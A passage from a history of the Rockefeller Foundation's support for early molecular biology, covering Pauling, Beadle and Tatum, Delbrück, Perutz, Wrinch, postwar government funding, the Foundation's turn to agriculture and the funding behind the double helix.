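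His British rivals, Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz, had surveyed possible folds in 1950 and missed this one. They had let the links twist, and had assumed that each turn would contain a whole number of amino acids. But when Perutz read Pauling's paper, he saw how to test it. A rise of 1.5 ångströms should produce its own mark on an X-ray film, and Bragg's law gives the position:

sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 1.5) = 0.513, so θ = 30.9°

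The beam bends through twice that angle, about 62°, so on a film 40 millimetres behind the fibre the mark would appear about 75 millimetres from the centre, beyond the edge of the films people normally used. The mark also appears only if the fibre is tilted at the correct angle to the beam. Perutz tilted a horsehair and found it. The helices in hair turned out to twist around each other like the strands of a rope, which accounts for Astbury's 5.1 ångströms.

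Pauling's protein work, which the Foundation funded, also included a clear failure. In 1940 he suggested that an antibody is a chain that folds around whatever foreign molecule it meets. Two years later he and Dan Campbell reported that they had made antibodies in a flask this way. Other chemists could not repeat the experiment. The theory was wrong because the order of an antibody's amino acids determines its shape.

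### Beadle, Ephrussi and Tatum

Beadle was a geneticist at Caltech, and Ephrussi was an embryologist from Paris who came there on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1934. They wanted to know what genes do. In Paris the next year, they took the small disc of tissue that would become an eye out of one fruit-fly larva and injected it into another. The disc grew into an extra eye inside the host, and the eye's colour showed whether the host had supplied something the eye couldn't make itself.

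Normal flies have dark red eyes. Two mutants, vermilion and cinnabar, have bright red eyes because they lack a brown pigment. Discs from either mutant turned dark in a normal host, so the normal fly was supplying a missing substance. When Beadle and Ephrussi exchanged discs between the mutants, a vermilion disc turned dark in a cinnabar host, but a cinnabar disc stayed bright in a vermilion host. They explained this with a chain of reactions:

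starting material → substance 1 → substance 2 → brown pigment

Vermilion flies can't make substance 1, so they have no substance 2 either. Cinnabar flies make substance 1 but can't convert it to substance 2. A vermilion eye in a cinnabar host can therefore make substance 2 from the host's substance 1, while a cinnabar eye in a vermilion host gets no substance 2. Each gene seemed to control one step in this sequence.

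Beadle moved to Stanford and hired Tatum, a biochemist, to identify the substances. They spent several years on this, but in 1940 the German chemist Adolf Butenandt and his colleagues identified substance 1 first, building on Kühn's work with moths. According to Kohler, Weaver's division had supported Kühn as well as his competitors Beadle and Ephrussi.

Beadle and Tatum then reversed the method. They had been starting with a mutation and looking for its chemistry, which was slow, so they decided to choose known chemical reactions and look for mutations that stopped them. They used the bread mould *Neurospora*, which needs only sugar, salts and one vitamin, biotin, and makes everything else. Their procedure had four steps:

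1. They treated the mould with X-rays or ultraviolet light to cause mutations, and bred from it.
2. They grew each offspring on a rich medium containing vitamins and amino acids, where even a damaged strain could live.
3. They moved part of each strain to the minimal medium. A strain that stopped growing had lost the ability to make something.
4. They added vitamins and amino acids one at a time until the strain grew again.

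In 1941 Beadle and Tatum reported that three of about 2,000 strains were mutants, each unable to make a particular vitamin or part of one. They crossed the strain that needed vitamin B6 with normal mould, whose spores come in sets of eight. Four spores in each set could make the vitamin and four could not, as expected if the strains differed in a single gene.

Results like these led to the rule that one gene controls one enzyme, the protein that carries out a reaction. At a meeting in 1946 Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, objected that the method could hardly have found exceptions. A mutation that destroyed several vital functions would probably kill the mould even on the rich medium, so nobody would see it. In 1951 Norman Horowitz and Urs Leupold answered him with mutants whose defects appeared only at high temperatures, so they survived in the cool whatever functions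 they lost when warm. Many of these needed just one added substance when warm, which suggested that most genes did have a single primary function. Biologists later had to amend the rule because different genes often supply different chains of the same enzyme.

Weaver's money affected the speed of this work more than its direction. Beadle and Ephrussi chose their own question, and growing bread mould takes little more than test tubes, although testing thousands of strains takes many people. The fellowship that brought Ephrussi to California probably made the largest difference, because without it the two men might not have worked together.

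### Delbrück and the phage group

Delbrück became interested in biology after hearing Bohr lecture on light and life in 1932. In Berlin, he co-wrote a 1935 paper that treated the gene as a molecule and mutation as a change in its atoms. As Blue Skies Bench Space recounts, a Rockefeller fellowship in 1937 let him leave Germany and study fruit-fly genetics at Caltech, where he found the literature hopelessly convoluted.

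In the same building, Emory Ellis was studying bacteriophages (phages for short), viruses that infect bacteria. Delbrück joined him. They mixed phages with bacteria, took samples every few minutes, and spread them on plates of bacteria, where each infected cell or free virus made a visible hole. The number of holes stayed the same for about half an hour, then rose steeply as the infected cells burst, each releasing dozens of new viruses. Biologists now had something that reproduced in half an hour and could be counted by eye.

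In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who had also held a Rockefeller fellowship, used phages to find out whether bacteria mutate as other organisms do. A few bacteria usually survive when phages attack a culture. Contact with the phages might have made the survivors resistant, or they might have mutated earlier, while the culture was growing. Delbrück and Luria grew many small cultures separately and exposed each to phages.

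If contact with the virus causes resistance, every culture should have roughly the same number of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutation causes it, the number depends on when the mutation happened. A mutation five generations before the end leaves 2⁵ = 32 resistant bacteria, while a mutation in the last generation leaves one. Most cultures should then have few or no survivors, and an occasional culture should have a great many. Luria and Delbrück found this pattern, with a variance far above the mean.

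Delbrück and Luria gathered a group of researchers who agreed to work on the same few phages so they could compare results, and from 1945 Delbrück taught a summer course that recruited many more. Delbrück's fellowship was probably the best value of the awards described here. It paid for one man's living costs and travel, and phage work needed none of the expensive instruments that the Foundation was buying elsewhere. It also turned a theoretical physicist with an interest in genes into a full-time biologist, and he later gave the Foundation much of the credit. The officers chose him well, but they had sent him to study flies, and he found the right organism by luck.

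### Perutz's haemoglobin

Perutz came from Vienna to Cambridge in 1936 to work with the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, and lived on money from his family. Within about a year he had good X-ray pictures of haemoglobin crystals. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the money stopped. Bragg, who had just taken over Cambridge's physics laboratory, obtained a Foundation grant that paid Perutz as his assistant from January 1939. With wartime interruptions, the support lasted until 1945.

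The grant kept Perutz working on haemoglobin, which he had already chosen. This may have mattered as much as steering him to it would have, because few people in 1939 thought anyone could solve the structure of so large a molecule.

Max Perutz's work on haemoglobin went slowly, and an officer who judged it after an ordinary three-year grant would have seen very little. By 1947 he had learned something about the molecule's outline and how much water the crystals held, but he could not tell how the chains ran, and he was leaning towards a model of parallel rods, which proved wrong. In 1953 he found that he could work out how the scattered waves lined up by attaching heavy atoms to the haemoglobin and comparing the X-ray patterns with and without them. He had the overall shape of the chains in 1959, twenty-two years after his first X-ray pictures.

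### Wrinch's cyclols

Wrinch was an Oxford mathematician who turned to biology in the early 1930s, and the Foundation supported her from 1935. She noticed that, in theory, the links of a protein chain could react with one another and close into six-sided rings. Enough of these rings would turn the chain into a fabric, which could fold into a closed cage. She called the structures cyclols.

The theory was attractive because the simplest cages came only in certain sizes, with 72n² amino acids, where n is a whole number. This gives 72, 288, 648 and so on, which seemed to explain Svedberg's discovery that each protein has a definite weight. An amino acid in a protein weighs roughly 120 times as much as a hydrogen atom, so the cage with n = 2 would weigh:

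288 × 120 = 34,560

This was close to the 36,000 that chemists had measured for insulin, but the match was a coincidence, because they had measured the weight of a cluster of chains.

In 1938 Weaver asked Pauling to meet Wrinch and give his opinion, which was severe. The next year Pauling and the chemist Carl Niemann published a detailed refutation. When a cyclol forms, each link loses a strong double bond between carbon and oxygen, along with the extra stability from electrons spreading across a flat link. The new bonds don't make up for this loss, and Pauling and Niemann calculated that a cyclol would be less stable than an ordinary chain by about 28 kilocalories per mole for every amino acid. The energy available from heat at room temperature is only about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. The cages should therefore open into chains, and Wrinch could name no force strong enough to hold them closed.

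Her other evidence also failed. She and the chemist Irving Langmuir claimed that X-ray measurements of insulin supported the cage, but Bragg and Bernal showed that the data could not establish this. Cyclols should also have contained many hydroxyl groups (an oxygen joined to a hydrogen), but chemists did not find nearly as many as expected. In the early 1950s they did find the cyclol link in ergot, a fungus that grows on rye, so the reaction can occur in nature, but proteins are not built that way.

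Pauling was not a neutral judge, since he had a rival theory and the foundation funded him too. But he was right, and Weaver deserves some credit for asking a well-informed critic instead of an admirer. Funding Wrinch cost little because she needed no laboratory. The decision to fund her also shows Weaver's weakness for mathematical neatness, which he admitted in more general terms in his retrospect.

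### Rashevsky, Gurwitsch and the sex hormones

The Foundation also took a risk on Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who had worked for Westinghouse. It brought him to the University of Chicago in 1934 to build a mathematical biophysics modelled on theoretical physics.

His account of cell division is typical. Suppose a round cell of radius r makes some substance at a rate q per unit of volume, and the substance leaks out with diffusion coefficient D. In a steady state, the amount that crosses any inner sphere must equal the amount made inside it. It follows that the concentration at the centre exceeds that at the surface by:

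qr² / 6D

When the radius doubles, the difference quadruples. Rashevsky argued that the outward drift of molecules pushes on the cell's contents. In a small cell, surface tension holds the sphere together, but above a critical size the push overcomes it and the cell splits. His estimate of that size was close to the size of real cells.

Biologists were unimpressed, with some reason. Several of the constants were guesses, so the agreement was a weak test. A frog's egg is about a hundred times as wide as most body cells, yet it doesn't divide until it is fertilised. The model also left out chromosomes, although separating them is the main task of cell division. Rashevsky trained students and founded a journal, which in 1943 published an influential model of networks of nerve cells by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, but he had little effect on the new biology that Weaver wanted. The Foundation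 spent only about $0.5 million on mathematics in biology altogether, so its support for Rashevsky can't have cost much.

The Russian biologist Alexander Gurwitsch claimed that dividing cells give off ultraviolet rays that make other cells divide. In 1923 he pointed the tip of one onion root at the side of another and counted more dividing cells on the near side. Ordinary glass between the roots blocked the effect and quartz did not. He inferred that the rays were ultraviolet because glass stops most short ultraviolet light and quartz lets it through. Hundreds of papers followed. Kohler lists research on this "mitogenic radiation" among the projects that Weaver's division paid for under biophysics.

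The effect was small, and it depended on someone counting cells under a microscope while knowing what to expect. In 1937 Alexander Hollaender and Walter Claus, at Wisconsin, reported that a long search with better controls and sensitive detectors had found no convincing evidence of the rays.

The grant was worthwhile because it settled a doubtful claim, and Hollaender followed it with useful work on how ultraviolet light affects cells. In 1941 he and Chester Emmons reported that the wavelengths best at causing mutations in a fungus were the ones that nucleic acids absorb most strongly. This was good early evidence that genes contain nucleic acid, although few geneticists drew that conclusion.

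Weaver spent far more on sex hormones in the early years. In 1933 his $65,000 grant for sex research was 31 per cent of that year's money for vital processes, and more than six times Pauling's grant. Much of the science was sound. Chemists isolated the main hormones and worked out their structures, and Butenandt and Leopold Ruzicka shared a Nobel Prize for work in this area. But the research did not deliver the cures and rational control that Weaver had promised the trustees.

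### The institute that Cambridge did not get

In the early 1930s Joseph Needham, a biochemist at Cambridge, belonged to the self-named Theoretical Biology Club, a small circle that included Bernal, Wrinch, the embryologist C. H. Waddington and the philosopher Joseph Woodger. They wanted an institute where embryologists, biochemists, crystallographers and mathematicians would work together on how living things get their form. The encyclopedia entry *Needham, Joseph* describes their plans as arguably the first systematic discussion of molecular biology. Their proposal survives as the Bodleian Libraries' *Concrete memorandum forwarded to the Rockefeller Foundation* (1935), three typed pages with a section on "crystal physics applied to biology".

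The Foundation declined to fund the institute, although it sounds like exactly what Weaver was looking for. Six months earlier the trustees had forbidden large projects, and a permanent institute was the kind of commitment they were trying to escape. Weaver also thought that embryology was not ready for a large investment. *The conquest of vitalism or the eclipse of organicism* (2013) cites research showing that several of the club's members had unstable university posts and unorthodox scientific and political views. The Foundation usually expected a university to pay part of the cost, so it mattered whether Cambridge would support them.

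Those reasons come from the Foundation's general policy, and the officers may have had others. Needham was one of Britain's best-known left-wing scientists, for example, but it is hard to say whether this counted against him.

The refusal probably saved the Foundation from a costly disappointment in embryology. Needham's main project centered on the "organizer", a piece of tissue that sets up the body's main axis. Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold had discovered it in 1924 by transplanting tissue between newt embryos. The transplant caused a second embryo to form, mostly from the host's cells. Even boiled tissue could do this, which suggested that a chemical was responsible.

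*Optimistic Analysis* (Witkowski 1987) covers the search from 1933 to 1938. Needham, his wife Dorothy and Waddington crushed newt embryos, extracted the contents with ether, and put the extracts into other embryos. Of the 1,196 embryos in their first large study, 629 died before anyone could examine them. By 1935 they believed that the substance was a sterol, a relative of cholesterol and the sex hormones. Then they found that synthetic chemicals also worked. One, a hydrocarbon known to cause cancer, produced a second axis in 82 per cent of cases. Methylene blue, a common dye, also produced a second axis, though they agreed that it could not possibly be the natural substance.

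They concluded that the embryo's tissue already held the organizer substance in an inactive form, and that all sorts of chemicals could release it. This left them with no way to test a candidate, because a chemical that worked might be the natural substance or might only have released it. Waddington said as much in 1938, and the group gave up. Biologists identified the main natural signals, which are proteins, only in the 1990s. Their methods depended on cloning genes, so no institute opened in 1936 could have found these proteins.

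If anything was lost, it was in crystallography. Needham's institute would have given Bernal biochemists next door and a secure base for work on proteins ten years before the British government provided one in Cambridge. But the Foundation paid for part of this when it rescued Perutz in 1939. It also supported Wrinch separately, and in 1938 it gave a new wing to an established Cambridge laboratory where Honor Fell's group studied living cells, as Wellcome Collection's *Strangeways Research Laboratory* records. The officers were willing to fund nearly everything in Needham's plan except the institute, so how much was lost depends on what these people would have gained from working in the same building. They might have caught Wrinch's mistakes sooner, but they might also have spent more years on the organizer.

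### Genes as proteins

Most scientists in the programme who thought about the gene expected it to be a protein. Kay writes in *Molecules, Cells, and Life* that biochemists in the 1930s looked to proteins to explain all biological specificity, the way one molecule recognises or acts on just one other. She thinks this is partly why research on nucleic acids declined. The Rockefeller Institute led the work on proteins. In 1935 its chemist Wendell Stanley crystallised a plant virus and described it as a protein. Two British scientists soon found that the virus also contained about 6 per cent RNA.

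Weaver's choices largely followed this view. Pauling, Hogness, Wrinch and Astbury, four of the seven entries on his 1936 list, worked at least partly on proteins, and none of the seven worked mainly on nucleic acids. Wrinch had even suggested that a gene's identity lies in the order of amino acids along a protein. She was right that genes work by sequence, but they are made of nucleic acid, not protein.

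The programme did pay for some work on nucleic acids, including Caspersson's measurements in Stockholm. In 1938 Astbury and Florence Bell took the best X-ray pictures of DNA so far and correctly found that its bases lie flat on top of each other, about 3.3 ångströms apart. This was an important finding, but Astbury noticed that amino acids in a stretched protein chain have almost the same spacing. He took the structure of DNA, the genetic material, as a clue about proteins and guessed that the two molecules fit together in the chromosome. At Caltech, according to Kay, the geneticist Jack Schultz was one of the few who already believed that nucleic acids determine heredity.

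The mistaken belief that genes were made of protein did surprisingly little damage. Proteins were worth studying anyway, and Beadle and Delbrück could do their experiments without knowing what a gene was. X-ray methods developed for wool also worked on DNA. Weaver had funded a set of methods. If he had instead funded only research on the chemistry of the gene, and picked the projects by expert opinion, he would probably have wasted most of the money.

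| Bet | Reason for the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pauling | He could apply structural chemistry to living matter | Alpha helix, 1951; a failed theory of antibodies |
| Beadle, Ephrussi and Tatum | Chemistry might show what genes do | One gene, one enzyme |
| Delbrück | A physicist wanted to learn genetics | The phage group, after he gave up flies |
| Perutz | He had good crystals and no income | The shape of haemoglobin's chains, 1959 |
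| Wrinch | Geometry might explain proteins | Refuted by 1939 |
| Rashevsky | Biology might have a theory like that of physics | A journal and students, but little effect on biologists |
| Gurwitsch's rays | Cells might signal with ultraviolet light | No convincing evidence, 1937 |
| Sex hormones | Quick benefits for medicine and behaviour | Good chemistry; the promised cures did not arrive |
| Needham's institute (refused) | Too large, and embryology was not ready | The organizer search failed; protein work went on elsewhere |

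## War, government money and the Foundation's exit, 1940 to 1959

When the Foundation began paying Perutz in January 1939, he had few other possible sources of funding. Ten years later the British government was supporting his group, and an American biologist could apply to several federal agencies for money.

The war caused much of this change. In 1940 German armies occupied Copenhagen, Paris and Utrecht, where Weaver's division had funded laboratories. American scientists moved into military research, and Weaver spent much of the war directing mathematical research for the federal government. The government paid for research through contracts with universities, hospitals and companies. The medical contracts alone came to about $25 million over some six years, mostly for practical problems such as malaria, penicillin and blood substitutes. That was more than $4 million a year, compared with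 the $2.8 million Weaver's division had appropriated for all its work in 1938.

These contracts did little for molecular biology directly. But universities got used to taking government money for research, which many of their presidents had distrusted before the war, and the arrangement continued afterward.

### The new payers

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, took over the unfinished medical contracts in 1946 and built its own grants programme on them. Its budget rose from about $3 million in 1945 to about $50 million in 1950. Most of the money went to research on particular diseases, but less than 4 per cent of the 1950 budget would have been enough to match the Foundation's average annual spending on experimental biology.

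| Payer | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver's division, 1938 | $2.8 million | Everything it funded |
| The Foundation, average for 1932 to 1958 | $1.8 million a year | Experimental biology |
| US wartime medical contracts | About $25 million in all | Mostly applied medicine |
| NIH, 1945 | About $3 million | Its whole budget |
| NIH, 1950 | About $50 million | Its whole budget |
| NIH, 1960 | About $400 million | Its whole budget |
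| National Science Foundation, fiscal year 1953 | $0.8 million | Research grants in biology and medicine |

The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950 to support basic research, had a small budget at first. Its *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1953* (1953) gives a total appropriation of $4.75 million, with $830,586 for research grants in the biological and medical sciences, less than half the Rockefeller Foundation's average for experimental biology.

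The Atomic Energy Commission changed the field by supplying materials as well as money. A government reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began producing radioactive isotopes for sale in 1946, and the commission took over the program the next year. The first sale was a small quantity of carbon-14 for $367. Biochemists wanted carbon-14 more than any other tracer because nearly every kind of molecule in a cell contains carbon, but cyclotrons could make very little of it. By 1955 Oak Ridge had sent out more than 60,000 shipments of isotopes.

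In Britain the main funder was the government's Medical Research Council (MRC). In 1947 it set up a unit in Cambridge for Perutz and John Kendrew to study the molecular structure of biological systems. It also funded a larger group at King's College London under John Randall, a physicist who had helped invent the device that made wartime radar much more powerful. By February 1951, according to King's College London's *The momentum builds*, biophysics there had 26 academic staff and 23 technicians. A typical Rockefeller project grant of $6,700 a year could not have paid for a group of that size.

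The Foundation's officers kept some influence over the new money. Gregg chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee for biology and medicine. Weaver later joined the governing board of the National Science Foundation, which lists him as a member in *National Science Board, Staff, Committees, and Advisory Panels* (1958). Their influence therefore probably fell more slowly than the Foundation's share of the spending, though each was only one of many members on his board or committee.

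### What the government money needed

Government grants could produce results quickly only if laboratories were ready to use them. By 1945 the field needed people who could work across the old disciplines, permanent jobs for them, instruments that gave reliable measurements, organisms suited to experiments on genes, and some idea of which molecules to study.

The Foundation had contributed most to the field's instruments. By the end of the war, researchers had adapted ultracentrifuges, electrophoresis, tracers and X-ray methods to biology, and a number of laboratories knew how to use them. The Foundation can also reasonably claim credit for the field's experimental organisms, because it had supported Beadle and Tatum's work on bread mould and brought Delbrück to the laboratory where he began working on phages.

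The Foundation's part in supplying the field's scientists is harder to separate from other causes. Rheinberger names Chargaff, Delbrück, Luria, Perutz, the biochemist Severo Ochoa and the phage researcher Gunther Stent among the émigrés who helped to found the field. The Foundation had paid at least three of the six, and it helped many refugee scientists to settle. But most of them moved because of fascism and would have needed work somewhere. In the 1930s Weaver had needed to persuade physicists to move into biology, but the war led more of them to do so. Maurice Wilkins, who had worked on the atomic bomb, wanted a more useful subject and joined Randall at King's.

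The best clue about which molecule to study, Avery's 1944 report on DNA, came from the Rockefeller Institute, outside the programme. The Foundation had done least to provide permanent jobs, since Weaver had avoided the chairs and departments that biophysics needed. The Medical Research Council gave Perutz's and Randall's groups that security. Overall, the Foundation had prepared the methods and many of the people without building a discipline.

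### Caltech and the stabilising grants

The Foundation made its largest promises to Caltech's chemists and biologists, totalling $800,000, between 1946 and 1948, just as other money was arriving. The new funders did not cover everything Pauling and Beadle wanted to do. Together, the Foundation and the polio charity covered only 40 per cent of the yearly cost of Pauling and Beadle's joint plan. Federal agencies also tended to pay for specified work over short periods, whereas the Foundation's seven-year commitment let Caltech hire people before it knew which other grants would come through.

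By the early 1950s this had become a general complaint. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1953* (1953), Rusk wrote that university presidents were warning of "projectitis". Scientists spent their time renewing short grants, and universities withheld tenure because they could not be sure of the money. The complaint was awkward for the Foundation, which had made the short project grant its favourite tool in the 1930s. Once many agencies offered similar grants, another one from the Foundation added less.

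Weaver's answer was a looser kind of grant for a few outstanding scientists and departments. It ran for five or seven years, and the Foundation did not specify how the recipient should spend it. The recipient could draw up to about 50 per cent more than the yearly average in any one year. With a grant of $350,000 over seven years, for example, a laboratory could spend $75,000 in a year when other funding failed and much less in a good one. It kept whatever it did not spend. In an internal memorandum of 1953, which he quoted in his retrospect for the Foundation, Weaver compared this money to the mortar between bricks. If another university tried to hire a promising young researcher, the laboratory could immediately promise to keep paying them, even if the grant that would eventually cover the salary was still months from approval.

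MIT received a grant of this general type for biology in 1952. The next year Caltech received one for chemical biology, and Cornell, Stanford and Wisconsin received others. These grants look more like Rose's gifts to institutions than like the three-year projects of 1935, although they were smaller than Rose's gifts and eventually ran out. Weaver's view of endowments had not changed, but he was looking for what the federal agencies did badly.

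### Why Weaver left

The stabilising grants were partly a way for the Foundation to withdraw from the field. From about 1951 Weaver reduced project support for biology in the United States and made "definitive final grants" to about half a dozen groups that the Foundation had supported for years. He explained that large sums for biology were now available from the NIH, the National Science Foundation, the Atomic Energy Commission, the armed services and the disease charities.

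This followed from his old test for a good investment, which ruled out fields that already had plenty of money. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes Weaver as the architect of the exit and says he also wanted it so that the Foundation could turn to agriculture, where plant breeders could use the new biology to reduce hunger.

The Foundation had started in agriculture almost by accident. In 1941 it sent three specialists, Richard Bradfield, Paul Mangelsdorf and Elvin Stakman, to Mexico to see whether it could help farmers there. The resulting programme cost only $60,000 in its first three years, then nearly $200,000 in the fourth, and kept growing. Its staff bred maize, beans and wheat that suited Mexican conditions and resisted disease. In 1950 the Foundation started a similar programme in Colombia.

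The formal change came out of a commission that the Foundation appointed in the spring of 1950 to decide the future of its International Health Division. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1951* (1951), its officers had come to see population growth and the supply of food and other resources as a single world problem. After the commission had worked for a year, the Foundation renamed Weaver's division Natural Sciences and Agriculture. Weaver was on the commission, as were Bradfield, Mangelsdorf and Stakman, who were unlikely to be neutral about agriculture. The published summary gives reasons for expanding agriculture but does not assess what experimental biology might achieve next.

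The archive dates the end of the programme to 1951, but the grants continued. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1954* (1954) still lists biochemistry, biophysics and biomathematics in its contents. In 1953, most of the grants for research on growth and metabolism went abroad, often to places where money was still short. By 1955 the Foundation had separate directors for agriculture and for biological and medical research, and Weaver oversaw both as a vice-president. He retired in 1959.

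By 1953 the division's original interest had become a small part of its spending. Of the $5.4 million it appropriated that year, about $103,000, or 2 per cent, went to grants under the heading "bio-molecular structure", which the report said many people now called molecular biology. Some related work, including Caltech's, came under other headings. David Harker in Brooklyn, who was trying to find the complete structure of the protein ribonuclease and had already received $201,115, got $65,000 of this money. Perutz and Bragg received $4,000 for a camera and two calculating machines. Kendrew, in the same Cambridge unit as Perutz, obtained the first rough three-dimensional structure of a protein in 1957, while Harker's group did not finish ribonuclease until 1967. The larger grant therefore went to the group that succeeded later, although Perutz's unit depended mainly on the MRC by then and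 may have needed only a small grant from the Foundation.

In *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy*, the historian Abir-Am (2010) judges the exit more harshly than Weaver did. She describes a foundation that enjoyed "solitary splendor" between the wars, failed to adapt to postwar science policy, and eventually opted out.

Her criticism seems a little unfair for the United States, where the Foundation could not have kept its old share of the field against the NIH and the stabilising grants were a sensible adaptation. It is stronger for continental Europe. Rheinberger dates serious government interest in molecular biology there to about 1960, so the Foundation could still have been an important funder for most of the 1950s. Instead it made many small grants, such as $4,000 for protein chemistry in Brussels.

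But the money produced results in agriculture. The field programmes in Mexico employed Norman Borlaug, whose wheat varieties later spread to India and Pakistan and won him the Nobel Peace Prize. Mexico had been importing more than 300,000 tons of wheat a year, and by 1955 it expected soon to need no imports, although irrigation and fertiliser also contributed. Molecular biology would probably have grown quickly in the 1950s even without another few million Rockefeller dollars, but it is much less clear that anyone else would have paid for Borlaug's work on wheat.

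### Who paid for the double helix

The Foundation had been cutting its American biology grants for about two years when Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in April 1953. They worked in Cambridge and found the structure by building models. The best X-ray evidence came from King's College London, where Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin studied DNA fibres separately and on bad terms.

Watson had taken his doctorate under Luria at Indiana University in 1950. He went to Copenhagen on a National Research Council fellowship financed by the drug company Merck. In the autumn of 1951 he moved to Cambridge without the fellowship board's approval, and the board cut his award short. The polio charity that was supporting Caltech then paid him. Crick had held an MRC studentship since 1947. He spent two years at the Strangeways laboratory in Cambridge, where the Foundation had paid for a new wing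 in 1938, and joined Perutz's MRC unit in 1949.

Wilkins worked in Randall's MRC unit. He first took up ultraviolet studies of nucleic acids in cells. *King's work begins*, from King's College London, traces these studies to earlier publications by Caspersson, whom the Foundation had supported, and the Belgian Jean Brachet. Franklin arrived in January 1951 on a three-year fellowship from Turner and Newall, a British asbestos company. Her student Raymond Gosling had taken earlier pictures with Wilkins, using an X-ray tube borrowed from the navy. Franklin used a finer tube developed by physicists at Birkbeck College, and DNA that the Swiss chemist Rudolf Signer had given away at a meeting in London.

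The Foundation paid for part of the King's laboratory. The Lindau Nobel Mediatheque's *Prof. Dr. Maurice Hugh Frederick Wilkins* reports that Randall built up the biophysics unit with money from both the Foundation and the MRC. Weaver listed Randall's group among his grants for joint work by physicists and biologists.

| Person or laboratory | Main payer, 1950 to 1953 | Link to the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
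| Watson | Merck, then the polio charity | His teacher Luria had held a Rockefeller fellowship |
| Crick | MRC | He had worked in a laboratory that the Foundation helped to build |
| Wilkins | MRC | The Foundation helped to fund his laboratory |
| Franklin | Turner and Newall | The same laboratory |
| The Cambridge unit | MRC | The Foundation had paid Perutz from 1939 to 1945 |
| The King's unit | MRC and the Foundation | Direct |

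Only the King's grant directly linked the Foundation to the discovery of DNA's structure at the time, and the MRC was clearly a more important funder of both laboratories than the Foundation. Philanthropy Roundtable claims that Rockefeller grants bought X-ray equipment in the Cambridge laboratory that was "central to the mapping of DNA". The claim fits King's better, because the decisive pictures of DNA were taken there.

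In December 1952 Randall's unit reported its progress to the MRC. The report, held in Wellcome Collection's *Papers of M H F Wilkins* (1952), includes findings on nucleic acids by Wilkins, Franklin and Gosling. Perutz, who was on the committee that received it, showed it to Watson and Crick. Crick realised from Franklin's measurements of the crystal's symmetry that the two chains of DNA run in opposite directions.

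The Foundation's older grants contributed ideas and methods. Watson and Crick copied Pauling's way of building models, which had produced the alpha helix two years earlier. Crick had helped work out how a helix scatters X-rays, in order to test Pauling's structure. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who had trained with Pauling, shared their office while on a Guggenheim fellowship. He told them the textbooks showed hydrogen atoms in the wrong places on two of the bases. After moving the atoms, Watson found that adenine paired with thymine and guanine with cytosine, which explained Chargaff's measurements of the bases. (The US Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency, had paid for much of Chargaff's work.) The Caltech link probably helped Watson and Crick more than any equipment the Foundation bought in these years, although Pauling himself published a wrong structure for DNA in February 1953.

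### The takeoff

The double helix suggested how genes copy themselves. If the two chains separate, each can serve as a pattern for a new partner. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested this at Caltech with two tools from the 1930s, heavy nitrogen and the ultracentrifuge. They grew bacteria for many generations on heavy nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and spun their DNA in a dense salt solution, where it settled at a level that depended on its density. After one generation, all the DNA lay halfway between heavy and light. After two, half was still at the halfway level and half was light, as expected if every new molecule keeps one old chain.

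The next problem was how the order of bases determines the order of amino acids. Pairs of bases give only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, too few for twenty amino acids, while triplets give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1961 Crick, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues used phages to show that the cell probably reads bases in triplets. Adding one base to a gene ruined it, because every later triplet shifted by one place. Adding two also ruined it, but adding three close together often restored its function, because the triplets after the third added base were read correctly again.

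That year other researchers found messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein. Rheinberger points out how international this work was. François Jacob came from Paris and Brenner from Cambridge to do one of the main experiments with Meselson at Caltech, while François Gros, also from Paris, worked with Watson at Harvard.

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the first triplet of the genetic code in 1961 at the NIH's laboratories. They made RNA that contained only one base, uracil, and added it to the contents of broken bacterial cells. In separate tests they labelled different amino acids with radioactive carbon to see which ones the extract would join into a chain. Only phenylalanine gave a strong result, so three uracils must stand for phenylalanine. By 1966 biologists had worked out all 64 triplets. Neither man belonged to the phage group or to the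 Caltech and Cambridge circles, and the government paid for the experiment. The Foundation's old network had produced much of the field's rapid growth, but people outside it could now make discoveries just as important.

The new institutes followed the early results. Perutz's group worked partly in a temporary hut until 1962, when the MRC opened its Laboratory of Molecular Biology on the edge of Cambridge. Frederick Sanger's group joined it there, and the laboratory began with about 40 scientists. In Germany, Delbrück helped establish an institute of genetics at the University of Cologne. The institute opened the same year with a lecture by Bohr, whose lecture thirty years earlier had drawn Delbrück to biology. Other European governments founded institutes during the 1960s, partly because they feared falling behind the United States.

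Private organizations also supported the field. A commercial publisher, Academic Press, launched the *Journal of Molecular Biology* in 1959 with Kendrew as editor. In 1964 European scientists founded the European Molecular Biology Organization to run fellowships and courses across the continent. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German charity, paid for much of its early work, and governments took over its regular funding only around 1970.

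## The historians' dispute over what the programme caused

By 1970 molecular biology was a large and prestigious field, and Weaver, by then retired, claimed part of the credit. Historians have since reached very different conclusions about his programme. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because historians use "caused" to refer to different effects.

| What the programme may have caused | What one would have to show |
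|---|---|
| Research results | Scientists would have made the same discoveries later, or not at all |
| Techniques in use | Biologists would have waited longer for tracers, ultracentrifuges and X-ray methods |
| A discipline | The field's posts, institutes and journals would have appeared later, or not at all |
| A direction | Biologists would have studied different things, or studied them in a different way |

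A funder can have one of these effects without the others. A biochemist who got an ultracentrifuge in 1938 had a new technique but still worked in a biochemistry department. In 1962 the MRC opened an institute for people who had already made some of their best discoveries.

### Weaver's claim and Kohler's manager

In a passage of his autobiography that Rees reprints, Weaver called the Foundation's support "vital in encouraging and accelerating and even in initiating" molecular biology. These three claims differ greatly in strength. A funder encourages research simply by paying for it, but accelerates it only by bringing about results that would otherwise have come later, and initiates it only by starting work that nobody else would have started.

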